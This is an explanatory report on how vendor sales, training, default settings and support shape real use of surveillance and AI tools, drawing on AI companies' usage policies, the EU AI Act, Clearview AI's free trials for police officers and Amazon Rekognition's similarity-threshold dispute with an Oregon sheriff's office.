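# How vendor training, sales and support shape the way customers use powerful AI tools

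## Acceptable-use policies and the other ways a vendor influences use

An acceptable-use policy is a company's written rules for how customers may use its product. Companies that sell surveillance tools to police and companies that sell access to AI models both publish such policies, and usually make them part of the contract. They also employ salespeople, installers, trainers and support staff, who teach customers how to get results. Their advice can agree with the policy or go well beyond what it allows, and someone who uses the tool every day may know the trainer but never have opened the policy.

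The vendor is the company that makes or sells the tool. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a police department, a bank or a ministry. The user is the individual who operates it, such as an officer or an analyst. Terms vary between documents. EU law's "provider" is roughly the vendor, and some AI companies call every customer a "user", including corporations. Sometimes a reseller builds another vendor's model into its own product and sells that to the deployer, and the user is then subject to both companies' rules.

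### From the sale to daily habit

Suppose a police department buys a face-search tool. The policy arrives with the contract, and perhaps a lawyer reads it. The vendor reaches the officers by other channels:

- Trials and sales messages come first, often before there is a contract at all. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, went straight to individual police officers with free trials and sales emails.
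- At installation someone chooses the settings, or leaves the defaults, which stay in place until somebody changes them. Whether the search box demands a case number before it will run is a setting.
- Training gives officers their first searches and their idea of a normal one. Vendors call the whole stretch from account setup to first tasks onboarding.
- Support staff answer the questions that come up later, and an answer that gets one officer past an obstacle tends to travel round the office.
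- After the sale the vendor can watch how the customer uses the tool. An audit log, the record of who used it, when and for what stated reason, can expose abuse. Usage figures also go to customer-success staff, whose job is to keep customers using the product and renewing, and who have every reason to ask why half the accounts are idle.

A year on, the officers have habits. The policy may not have changed by a word in that time.

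### What the clauses of one policy do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the more detailed policies. The current version of its *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy covers far more people than those who pay Anthropic: individuals who use the Claude apps, businesses that build on the models, customers who buy through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, and the end users of those businesses' products.

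Anthropic flatly bans some uses of Claude. Nobody may use it to make or suggest a decision to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone, or to track a person without consent through their location, biometrics, online activity or associations. Anthropic lists facial recognition and predictive policing among its examples, and it also bans building or improving surveillance tools for those purposes. The bans apply to uses rather than industries, so a police department may still have Claude do legal research. Officers who use it this way will often be close to a banned use. For example, an officer may ask what the burglary statute requires but not which of four suspects to look at first.

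Anthropic permits other uses on conditions. These "high-risk" uses fall into eleven areas, including credit, hiring, insurance, housing and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must be told that AI played a part in the decision. Some work is exempt, such as internal drafting that is not itself the recommendation, and some decisions entirely in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, do not need human review.

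Much depends on the word "meaningfully". A bank whose loan officers approve several hundred recommendations a day with little scrutiny could claim to comply, and Anthropic would struggle to prove otherwise from what it can see. Whether the officers' review is meaningful probably depends mainly on how the bank trains them. The conditions have also changed. In a 2025 update Anthropic limited them to consumer-facing outputs, excluding dealings between businesses, but they now apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation. A deployer that trained its staff on the 2025 text may have taught them an exemption that no longer exists.

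The policy binds the customer only through the contract. An older, archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms incorporated the policy by reference and allowed Anthropic to update it. The customer had to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own users comply, and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. That standard is soft enough that a deployer that emailed the policy to its staff once and a deployer that tested every analyst on it could both argue that they had met it.

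A vendor can also monitor use and cut off access. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and when it suspects a violation, the company may warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Separate filters block some outputs in real time, though triggering a block does not by itself count as a violation. Suspension can cause a customer losses, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the June 2025 commercial terms under which Anthropic accepts no liability for them, including lost data and profits.

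Anthropic uses these powers. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Account holders filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of the number appealed. The number of bans is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats customers such as police departments and banks, because a banned account may belong to one person with a free login. Anthropic can also ban accounts for breaching the consumer terms or the rules on supported countries.

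A vendor's public policy does not always apply as written. Anthropic may sign contracts with government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It also runs access programmes in the life sciences and cybersecurity that give approved customers functions it withholds from others. In cybersecurity, AI companies attach further conditions to models with advanced hacking capabilities.

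OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets a different limit for police. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid law-enforcement, intelligence and national-security purposes unless the company has reviewed and approved them. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This restores, for some customers, a check that OpenAI once applied widely. Until November 2022 it required developers to register their applications, and then it switched to monitoring for violations. Under OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), permissions in contracts signed before the change remain valid. The public pages alone therefore don't show what a particular ministry may do with either company's models.

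### Whether the rule, the vendor's staff or the workplace decides

One view is that written rules do govern use, as long as the vendor enforces them. The vendor can end the service, which a trainer cannot do. Deployers employ lawyers and auditors who read contracts, and safeguards (technical limits such as trained refusals and filters) block requests that the policy prohibits. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of the rules that AI developers attach to their models, gives this view some support. Rules are harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but according to the study, private companies that license them can still be expected to comply, because breaking the terms carries legal risk.

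How much an acceptable-use policy influences customers depends largely on whether the vendor can enforce it. The same study finds that developers of open models have few ways to see how a model is used when a customer runs it on its own machines or another organisation hosts it. Many would also face legal barriers to enforcement. A vendor that serves a closed model from its own computers is much better placed to monitor use and enforce its policy, unless a reseller comes between it and the deployer.

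The opposing view is that users learn the real rules from the vendor's staff and from the settings. If a search runs with the reason field blank, the officer learns that reasons are optional, whatever the contract requires. If the trainer's favourite example is a use that the policy forbids, the class will remember the example. On this view, vendors tend not to enforce the policy, because they would have to punish customers for doing what the vendor's own employees taught them, and would lose revenue. The view is most plausible where the user never sees the policy, or where the policy relies on words such as "reasonable" and "meaningfully" that somebody has to interpret.

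Acceptable-use policies and the vendor's other influences may both matter little compared with the deployer's own culture. Sergeants, colleagues and caseloads shape how police officers work, so two departments could sign the same contract, receive the same training and keep the same default settings, yet use the tool quite differently. Loose use after loose training does not prove that the vendor is to blame, because a department that already had loose habits may have preferred a vendor with loose training.

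Four questions help to tell these explanations apart in a given case:

1. What did the written rule allow or forbid?
2. What did the vendor's staff or settings encourage?
3. What did users do?
4. What did the vendor do next?

If users broke the policy and stopped once the vendor cut them off, the policy did affect use, though late. If they did what the trainer had shown them, against the policy, and the vendor let it continue, then the vendor's staff and settings set the rules in practice. If the policy and training agreed and users ignored both, the deployer's culture is the more likely cause. Real cases will be messier, and the known ones skew towards failure because nobody has a reason to sue a department that follows the policy or to request its emails.

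### How the EU AI Act treats sales talk and instructions

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Whether a system is high-risk depends a good deal on its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". The definition does not mention training or support, though a trainer's advice could plausibly count as a "statement".

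A vendor cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote those uses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a vendor presents a general-purpose system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Anthropic's usage policy, which allows credit and hiring decisions under certain conditions, would seem to fall under that reading. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

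The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. Police who run a biometric search for a suspect after the event need authorisation within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a potential suspect. They must document every use in the case file and may not take a decision that harms someone based solely on the system's output.

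Under the EU AI Act, sales material helps determine the provider's obligations, but the deployer must follow the instructions for use. A police department that followed a salesperson's suggestion against the manual would itself be in breach, even though the suggestion could also count against the vendor. The department could also take on the provider's obligations if it changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it became high-risk, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines.

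Few of these duties apply yet. The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to most stand-alone uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. Stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, and National Law Review confirms that these include law-enforcement AI. AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened a duty directly related to training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate". They must now take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

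The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. This grace period covers a type and model, so a vendor may keep selling new copies of an unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A European police force that buys a face-search tool today could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the law requires the force to follow the tool's instructions for use.

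## Clearview AI: free trials for individual police officers

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photo, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera, and the software looks for similar faces in pictures from social media, news sites and other public web pages. If one of the results is somebody's online profile, the officer may have a name within seconds. Clearview copied the pictures without asking the websites or the people pictured for permission. It advertised a database of nearly 2 billion faces in mid-2019 and more than 3 billion by early 2020.

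In January 2020, after news reports had drawn attention to Clearview, the company publicly set out who could use its tool. According to the reporters Haskins and Mac, its code of conduct allowed use only for law-enforcement or security purposes that the user's employer had authorised. Clearview promised "strict guidelines and safeguards" in a blog post on 23 January, and stated in a later post that officers were "required" to have a supervisor's permission before creating an account. For months beforehand, it had offered accounts directly to officers without asking whether a supervisor knew.

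### The emails to a detective in Yarmouth

The police in Yarmouth, Massachusetts, released the messages that one of their detectives received from Clearview AI (2020) between July 2019 and January 2020. The first was an advertisement for a free trial with "no strings attached", sent on 9 July through CrimeDex, a service that sends crime alerts to investigators. CrimeDex's staff added a note saying that they did not normally run vendors' advertisements as alerts but were making a rare exception. They ran a Clearview advertisement as an alert again in November.

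The detective received the invitation on 15 July and, a minute later, a guide called "How to use Clearview" with three tips. The first was to search a lot. The account had no search limit, and Clearview suggested trying to reach 100 searches and using a selfie or a celebrity's photo to see how powerful the technology was. The second was to send in colleagues' names and email addresses so that Clearview could "sign them all up too". The third was to put Clearview in touch with whoever handled procurement if the detective was satisfied at the end of the trial.

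The detective's superiors appear in the guide only there, as possible buyers. Clearview did not ask whether anyone had approved the account, and it did not tell the detective which searches were off limits. The guide ended with an "official disclaimer", parts of which were strict. It stated that results were "indicative and not definitive", that officers had to do further research to verify an identity, and that the product was not meant to supply evidence in court. These rules covered only what to do with a match, so an officer could look up a neighbour out of curiosity without breaking them, as long as the officer verified the result.

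On 21 January 2020, Clearview again encouraged the detective to search. It suggested trying a selfie, then friends or family, or a celebrity such as George Clooney, and reminded the detective that searches were unlimited: "So feel free to run wild with your searches." On 23 January, the day of the blog post about strict guidelines, it sent an email asking whether the detective could reach 100 searches. The company said that, in its experience, investigators who passed that number had the best chances of solving crimes. This is a weak reason to search more, since detectives with heavy caseloads will both run more searches and solve more cases.

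Officers have a reasonable argument for running a selfie through the software, since they can't tell whether a face search works without trying it on someone whose identity they already know. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, told BuzzFeed News, a US news site, that he had searched for two people he knew and concluded that the software did not work as advertised. But such a test takes only a few searches, and friends and relatives have not necessarily agreed to take part.

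Clearview went further with referrals in Green Bay, Wisconsin. Haskins and Mac found that in September 2019 it told officers there about an "Invite User" button that would immediately give any colleague a demo account, with "No limits" on how many they invited. The software, as well as the sales pitch, therefore let officers sign up without a supervisor's approval. Green Bay later agreed to a $3,000 licence.

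Clearview's sales examples also showed officers how to follow up a match. Its November advertisement on CrimeDex described a bomb scare in which a search using a camera still found a similar face in an online profile in under five seconds. The investigator then searched the profile picture, which led to a news report about a man of the same name. Police charged him. However, an officer who copies this method treats a possible match as the suspect. If the first match is wrong, the second search will mostly find more pictures of the wrong person.

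### The leaked usage data

In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published a table of 1,803 publicly funded agencies whose employees had used or tested Clearview before February 2020, according to leaked data. Besides police departments, the table included the Air Force, state attorneys general, health-care organisations and public schools. Their employees had run almost 340,000 searches, an average of roughly 190 per agency. More than 40 people in the New York Police Department (NYPD) had run over 11,000 searches, while Mountain Brook, Alabama, a town of about 20,000 people, accounted for nearly 590.

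BuzzFeed News obtained the data from an unnamed source who feared retribution. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed that the data were genuine. The reporters contacted every agency. Of these, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer, so the leak is the only evidence for most of the table. *Clearview Statement to Customers* (2020) provides some indirect support. In that email, Clearview AI admitted that someone had gained access to its list of client organisations, with the number of accounts and searches for each, though this does not prove that the newsroom's copy came from the same breach.

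A search in the data could also be a demonstration at a trade show, an officer looking up a colleague as a test, or a real attempt to find a suspect. The totals therefore measure how far the tool had spread, but they are weak evidence of how many investigations it affected.

Managers' ignorance of this use is easier to establish, because much of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves. Officials at 34 public bodies found employees using Clearview without approval, and 69 bodies first denied any use and then discovered some. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up on their own, but later found that a few had done so in 2019 and used Clearview to investigate threats against schools. In Tacoma, Washington, which had also denied using Clearview, an officer had run nearly 800 searches on a year-long free trial. Police in Alameda, California,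 kept running Clearview searches until at least February 2020, two months after the city's elected leaders voted to ban facial recognition.

An instructor at a National Guard counterdrug training centre in Washington state registered for Clearview without permission, then added it to a course open to federal, state, local and tribal officers. The Guard removed it after BuzzFeed News asked about it. Students on the course could reasonably have assumed that someone in authority had vetted the software.

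Free trials mattered so much because they bypassed the contract that binds a customer to the vendor's rules. BuzzFeed News saw Clearview contracts that warned paying agencies not to make an arrest based on a match alone. When an individual officer took a trial, the department had signed nothing and often did not know there were any terms to read. BuzzFeed News compared this method to the way office-software companies such as Slack and Dropbox win over individual employees, who then press their employer to buy. Employees who bypass the IT department to use office software mainly risk leaking company files, but Clearview's trials let police officers identify strangers.

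### How trials became habits or purchases

New York police officers continued to use Clearview informally long after a formal trial ended. BuzzFeed News reconstructed the relationship from emails between Clearview and the NYPD that the Legal Aid Society went to court to get. Some officers were using the tool daily by October 2018. In December the department agreed to a 90-day trial with no commitment to buy. The trial ended on 6 March 2019 and the department did not buy the tool, but officers kept signing up for free accounts until at least February 2020.

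Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, did much of the customer support himself. He reset passwords and asked one deputy inspector how the searches were going, adding "It's fun". In April 2019, after the formal trial had ended, a sergeant asked him for usage figures to show one of the "higher ups". He sent them, asked whether she had catalogued more success stories, and told her that Clearview could build most features she wanted, "especially with a contract :-)".

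The emails from Clearview AI show that in July of that year, another employee told an officer the company liked to thank people for success stories by extending their trials. This gave officers who wanted to keep the tool a reason to report hits but not misses. In the same message, she wrote that a user would "rarely get a false positive", but added in a disclaimer further down that matches were not definitive.

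The department's phones blocked the app, so several officers asked to use personal phones or email accounts instead. In December 2019 a detective wrote that he needed the sign-up link sent to his Gmail account. A Clearview employee replied that she had resent it, which allowed him to get around the department's restriction.

Clearview also spread through officers' referrals. One detective activated his account on 19 December 2019, and by 21 January he had sent Clearview the names of five NYPD colleagues, including a captain and a lieutenant. At least one of the five had an invitation the next morning. The detective had also referred three employees of the federal immigration agency ICE, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit*.

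An NYPD operations order of March 2015 might have stopped this. Under the order, only the Police Commissioner could accept a vendor's unpaid pilot or consent to a loan of products for testing. However, the order deals with offers to the department and does not mention officers who open free accounts on their own. A spokesperson later told the Southern Poverty Law Center that past practice neither authorised services such as Clearview nor specifically prohibited them. According to The Legal Aid Society, the department has since barred anyone outside two specialist units from using facial recognition.

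At the University of Illinois Chicago, the trial led to a sale. Campus police used free access to identify suspects in two cases in early 2019, a theft of $1,000 worth of tools and an armed robbery over a pair of trainers, according to Macaraniag's *'Don't stop at one search'*. Neither case led to charges. In August a Clearview employee wrote to a lieutenant that it was great to hear the department was "already having success solving cases", and the university bought a year's access for $2,500. Clearview refunded part of the money in April 2020, but the records don't include a reason. According to DAIL's case summary *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, the company closed all its Illinois accounts during litigation over the state's biometric privacy law. The refund may have been part of that.

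Police in the Australian state of Victoria did not buy Clearview and apparently used it little. At least five officers signed up from late 2019 and received the same advice to search a lot and aim for 100 searches, according to iTnews' *Victoria Police admits officers trialled Clearview AI facial recognition tool*. Leaked records show somewhat more than ten searches in total. The force first denied any use. After a freedom-of-information request, it admitted that a child-exploitation team had trialled the tool, but maintained that nobody had used it in an investigation. According to MLex's *Australian police continued to use Clearview AI despite privacy concerns, emails reveal*, officers stopped only after Clearview disclosed its data breach, so privacy concerns were apparently not the reason.

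Australia's privacy commissioner examined a similar trial in the Australian Federal Police. Ten members of the force's child-protection centre had opened accounts and uploaded images, including some of colleagues. They kept no record of who had used the tool, and nobody outside the centre's command knew about the trial, so the force's press office initially denied that it had happened, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*. The commissioner found that the force had broken privacy rules by skipping a required assessment. By then the force had tightened its controls on free trials, but the commissioner was not satisfied that this would prevent a repeat.

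Clearview sent much the same text to officers in Yarmouth, New York, Green Bay and Victoria. It offered them accounts and did not require anyone to tell their superiors, which explains how officers in so many places had accounts their superiors knew nothing about. The emails do not explain why a few officers in Victoria ran a dozen or so searches while New York's ran thousands. Some of that gap comes from the size of each force and how long its officers used Clearview, and some must come from local habits and caseloads.

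### The company's defence

Ton-That's main answer, which he gave to Haskins and Mac, was that Clearview had an administrative tool that let departments monitor their officers' searches, and that an administrator could revoke an account at any time for inappropriate use. He later told Macaraniag that the company's marketing had evolved, that it trained its law-enforcement customers and that it had "strong auditing features to prevent abuse".

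A police department that knew about Clearview's tool and asked for controls could get at least some of them. In spring 2019, Clearview sent named NYPD supervisors a daily report of how many searches the department had run and what share had produced a hit. A deputy inspector asked for each search to include a case number and the searcher's name, "to avoid misuse on our end", and Clearview later added a search history.

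However, a supervisor cannot monitor accounts that nobody has mentioned, so the Chula Vista captain would have had no reason to open even a very good audit tool. Even in New York, the daily reports contained only totals and hit rates, so a search for a burglar would have looked the same as a search for a friend. Hendrix and Carter (2021) reviewed the NYPD emails in *Emails between NYPD and Clearview AI obtained by FOIL request prompt questions* and found no reference to training or to limits on use.

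Haskins and Mac seem to overstate one criticism when they say the monitoring tool contradicted Clearview's assurance to officers that their searches were "always private". In the Yarmouth version of the email, that sentence is about uploaded photos, which the company promised not to add to its database. The sentence contains no promise to hide anything from a supervisor, though an officer who had just read "run wild" could easily have taken it that way.

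Clearview published its code of conduct only in January 2020, so its emails from the previous autumn did not contradict a public rule, and the company can fairly call them early marketing. It cannot fairly say the same of the messages sent to Yarmouth on 21 and 23 January, or of the guide that two New York officers received on 21 January, which advised them to take a selfie and refer colleagues.

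### Later rules and the 2022 settlement

BuzzFeed News found that between summer 2019 and February 2020, officers could get a free Clearview trial without a superior's approval or an administrator to monitor use. It reported that Clearview began requiring both after March 2020, and that a year later Clearview stated on its website that officers had to enter a case number before searching. Utah's legislature responded to the problem in 2021 with a bill that banned state agencies from accepting such trials.

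The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, sued Clearview in May 2020 under the Illinois biometric privacy law, and the two sides settled in May 2022. According to the ACLU's press release, *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, Clearview would stop offering trial accounts to individual officers without their employers' knowledge or approval. CyberScoop reported that this also covered federal officers. A government watchdog had found in 2021 that the trials made it hard for agencies to track who was using the product.

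The settlement's text is narrower. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview, nationwide, from giving paid or free access to most private companies and individuals, and to any government employee "who is not acting in their official capacity". It does not mention trials, employers' knowledge or a supervisor's approval. A detective who used an unapproved account on a real burglary could argue that this was official work. That argument would not work in Illinois, where for five years Clearview may not give access to state or local employees even when they are acting officially. Only the parties can enforce the agreement, so a police chief who discovered a secret account could not sue Clearview under it.

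Clearview admitted no liability but agreed to pay $250,000 in legal fees and $50,000 for advertisements telling Illinois residents how to opt out of search results. Its lawyer called the settlement "a huge win" and told Biometric Update, a trade publication, that the company would make no changes to its business model. The ACLU and the lawyer may both have been right, because Clearview had adopted its own approval rule two years earlier. If so, the settlement affected trials mainly by making it harder for Clearview to go back to the old method.

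Police kept using Clearview despite all this. In March 2021 Ton-That claimed that 3,100 US agencies had used the software. By July 2025 about 3,000 police departments were using it, roughly one in six in the country, according to a radio report cited by Biometric Update. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that use collapsed. Ton-That had lost his post in April 2025, and the company had given up 23 per cent of its ownership in a lawsuit. The judge signed the consent order on 11 May 2022, according to the ACLU, so the Illinois ban is still in force in December 2026 and expires in May 2027. The nationwide restriction on individual government employees has no end date, though a change in the law could allow Clearview to have it lifted.

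## Amazon Rekognition: a recommended setting that a police customer did not use

Amazon Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon rents out through its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Clearview sells police a finished search engine that already holds billions of faces, whereas a police department using Rekognition uploads its own gallery, usually mugshots, and builds its own software around Amazon's face comparison. The department therefore has to make more of the choices itself than a Clearview customer does.

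The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was the first law-enforcement agency in the country to use Rekognition, according to *Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police* (Harwell, 2019). In 2018 and 2019, the office was involved in a dispute over the similarity threshold setting and what Amazon had told police to do with it.

### How a similarity threshold works

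When Rekognition compares two faces, it gives the pair a similarity score out of 100. The threshold is the lowest score at which a candidate appears in the results. A separate setting limits the number of candidates.

Suppose a detective searches a shoplifter's face against 300,000 mugshots and asks for the five closest. The scores here are invented:

| Candidate | Score | Shown at 80% | Shown at 99% | Shown with no threshold |
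|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the shoplifter) | 99.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 94 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | 81 | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | 73 | No | No | Yes |

The 99 per cent setting looks ideal here only because the photo was good. With a blurred still, the shoplifter might score 96 per cent, and the search would show the detective no matches.

Now suppose the shoplifter has never been arrested and so isn't in the gallery. With a 99 per cent threshold, the detective correctly gets no results. At 80 per cent, the detective gets B, C and D, who are all innocent. With no threshold, the detective still gets five people, because the next-closest face takes the shoplifter's place in the list. All five are innocent, and the top result has a score of 94.

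That score does not mean the match has a 94 per cent chance of being right. Each system has its own scale, which is useful mainly for comparing candidates within that system, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). How often a match scored 94 is correct also depends on whether the suspect is in the gallery and on the gallery's size, since a larger one contains more lookalikes.

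### The ACLU's test and Amazon's reply

In July 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition on members of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). It built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with other people's mugshots. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20 per cent of Congress.

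Roughly one in 19 of the test's 535 searches produced a false match, which is the rate that matters to an officer running a search. The searches involved more than 13 million comparisons between faces, of which about two in a million were false matches.

Amazon blamed the test's misidentifications on the confidence threshold, which was set to the default of 80 per cent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who called that threshold acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. The spokesperson said Amazon guided police to use at least 95 per cent. Matt Wood, a general manager at AWS, then raised the recommendation to at least 99 per cent in a blog post (Wood, 2018), according to *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Amazon also reran the test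 on a larger dataset and found no misidentifications.

The rerun is a fair answer to the charge that Rekognition can't avoid false matches. But it doesn't show how many true matches a police department would lose at 99 per cent, or explain why a product that Amazon marketed to police had a default that Amazon considered unsuitable for them. The ACLU also pointed out that Amazon's website showed an 80 per cent score for "Face-Based User Verification". That example did involve human faces, but it is weaker than the ACLU suggested, because checking one person against one claimed identity gives far fewer chances for a false match than searching a gallery.

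### How the sheriff's office set its system

In early 2019 Gizmodo, a technology news site, asked the Washington County sheriff's office whether it followed Amazon's advice to use a 99 per cent confidence threshold. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," its spokesperson replied. The office said it had always treated results as leads rather than matches, and that investigators were not permitted to take enforcement action on a lead alone.

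It is hard to tell from the office's code exactly what the officers' searches filtered out. *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017), a post on Amazon's blog by the analyst who built the system, includes parts of the code. The web version requests five faces and sets no threshold, so Amazon's 80 per cent default presumably applied. This is consistent with Route Fifty (2017), which described the matching as "no less than 80 percent" accurate. However, a source inside the office told Gizmodo that searches used no threshold, and POGO describes a system that returned the top five matches however low they scored.

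The phone version contains the figure 0.85. POGO reads this as 85 per cent, but Rekognition's scores run to 100, so the threshold may have been 0.85 per cent, which would let almost every match through. Either way, the office's threshold was well below 99 per cent.

The office had some reason not to use the recommended 99 per cent threshold, which would have hidden even a correct match in its own training material. Officers learned the tool from a guide by the office's technology unit, which showed a correct match at 96.03 per cent and a wrong one at 94.66 per cent. The wrong match apparently came from a search for O. J. Simpson, who had never been in the county's jail. The unit told officers that a high percentage "still requires human interpretation".

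Before launch, the office tested accuracy on only 20 photos, which a detective sent of people he could identify. The staff picked the candidate that looked like the best match for each photo, and 75 per cent of the answers were right.

More than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, and police credited the tool with dozens of arrests. Officers also went beyond clear photos and searched with artists' sketches. The score for a sketch measures how much a mugshot resembles a drawing made from someone's memory, so it is hard to see what any threshold would mean.

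### What Amazon's staff had told the county

Amazon's staff had been in close contact with this customer for two years before the Gizmodo story. ACLU of Oregon's *Public records request related to the Amazon Rekognition facial recognition service* (2018) made many of their emails public. Like the keen employees who tried Clearview, the analyst started before his agency did, using AWS in his free time and building a prototype before approaching his superiors. On 31 January 2017 an Amazon account manager noticed the county's use of the new service and wrote to offer help, copying in the product team.

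Amazon soon wanted the county as a reference customer, with a logo and quote on Amazon's website, a conference talk and a blog post. The sheriff's executives hesitated because they worried about a "Big Brother vibe" and what the ACLU would think, and they wanted more "happy examples" first. The analyst pressed for approval, partly because he expected Amazon to keep a reference customer in mind when it planned new features. Amazon later put him in touch with a maker of police body cameras, whose head of innovation wanted to know how he had overcome resistance.

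ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* notes that Amazon gave the county "best practices" advice. The emails show that this advice came from an AWS engineer, who in July 2017 listed five items for immediate review: a second login step on the main account, separate accounts for daily administration, activity logging, limits on remote access, and a password policy. These are sensible protections against hackers, but they don't affect whether the software gives a deputy the wrong person's name.

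The released emails contain no advice about thresholds. The county withheld material covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and Amazon's staff talked with the analyst in person and by phone, so the subject may have come up elsewhere. The sheriff's office told Gizmodo that Amazon had supplied documentation and software support but had not trained its investigators directly. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County, who was building a similar system, called the documentation "very lacking or wrong".

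The blog post is stronger evidence, because Amazon's staff reviewed it closely before publishing it in June 2017. The Rekognition team approved the text. An editor asked for another success story, the public-relations and product teams had the suspects' photos removed, and the service team was uneasy about a remark on how long the indexing took. Nobody in those exchanges objected to the thresholds in the code or to the scores in the stories. In one story, a search for a hardware-store thief returned four matches that scored above 80 per cent. One man looked familiar, and a detective found him on Facebook in the same hoodie. Other police departments read the post as a guide, and the county sent it to at least two of them.

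The emails show that Amazon staff helped with almost everything except the threshold, and that they published an example Amazon would have called wrong a year later. The emails don't support POGO's stronger accusation that Amazon was "privately encouraging" police to use lower thresholds.

### Amazon's response and the halt on police use

Amazon did not discipline the sheriff's office. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that using a threshold below 99 per cent was not irresponsible, and the company declined to say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds. Amazon's documentation already allowed lower thresholds where a wider set of candidates was useful, such as in searches for missing people. Wood defended the sheriff's office on Twitter, saying that humans reviewed every lead. POGO reports that soon afterwards Amazon published guidelines under which police should always use 99 per cent for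 identification, or wherever civil liberties were at stake.

Police could ignore Amazon's recommended 99 per cent threshold without penalty. Amazon cited the figure when researchers found errors, but excused the police customer that did not use it. It could have changed the default for police accounts or made the threshold a condition of service. It could also have dropped the recommendation and defended low thresholds for generating leads, which is a respectable position.

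In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of Rekognition's facial recognition and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the halt until further notice, so the halt still applies in December 2026 unless Amazon has withdrawn it.

Amazon made an exception for organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children, including the company Marinus Analytics. The FBI has used Marinus's Traffic Jam service in trafficking investigations, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, so the exception may have let some investigators keep access to Amazon's software through a reseller.

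### "A lead, not grounds for arrest"

The sheriff's office had defended its setting by citing a rule common throughout the trade, that a match is only a lead and the grounds for an arrest must come from somewhere else. Clearview put a version of this rule in its disclaimer, and Amazon told police to treat a match as only one element of an investigation. If officers follow the rule, a low threshold mostly wastes their time and brings some innocent people unwelcome attention, but if they don't, someone wrongly matched with a score of 94 may go to jail.

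The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether police corroborate facial recognition matches before making arrests. The reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people with no independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

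Fifteen of the 23 departments, about 65 per cent, broke the rule at least once. That share is not an estimate for American police generally, because the 23 were the departments that kept usable records and shared them, and they may be better or worse than the rest. The Post also counted departments rather than arrests, so a department with one violation counts the same as one with twenty. Even if all 17 departments with vague records always followed the rule, 15 of the 40 that shared records broke it at least once.

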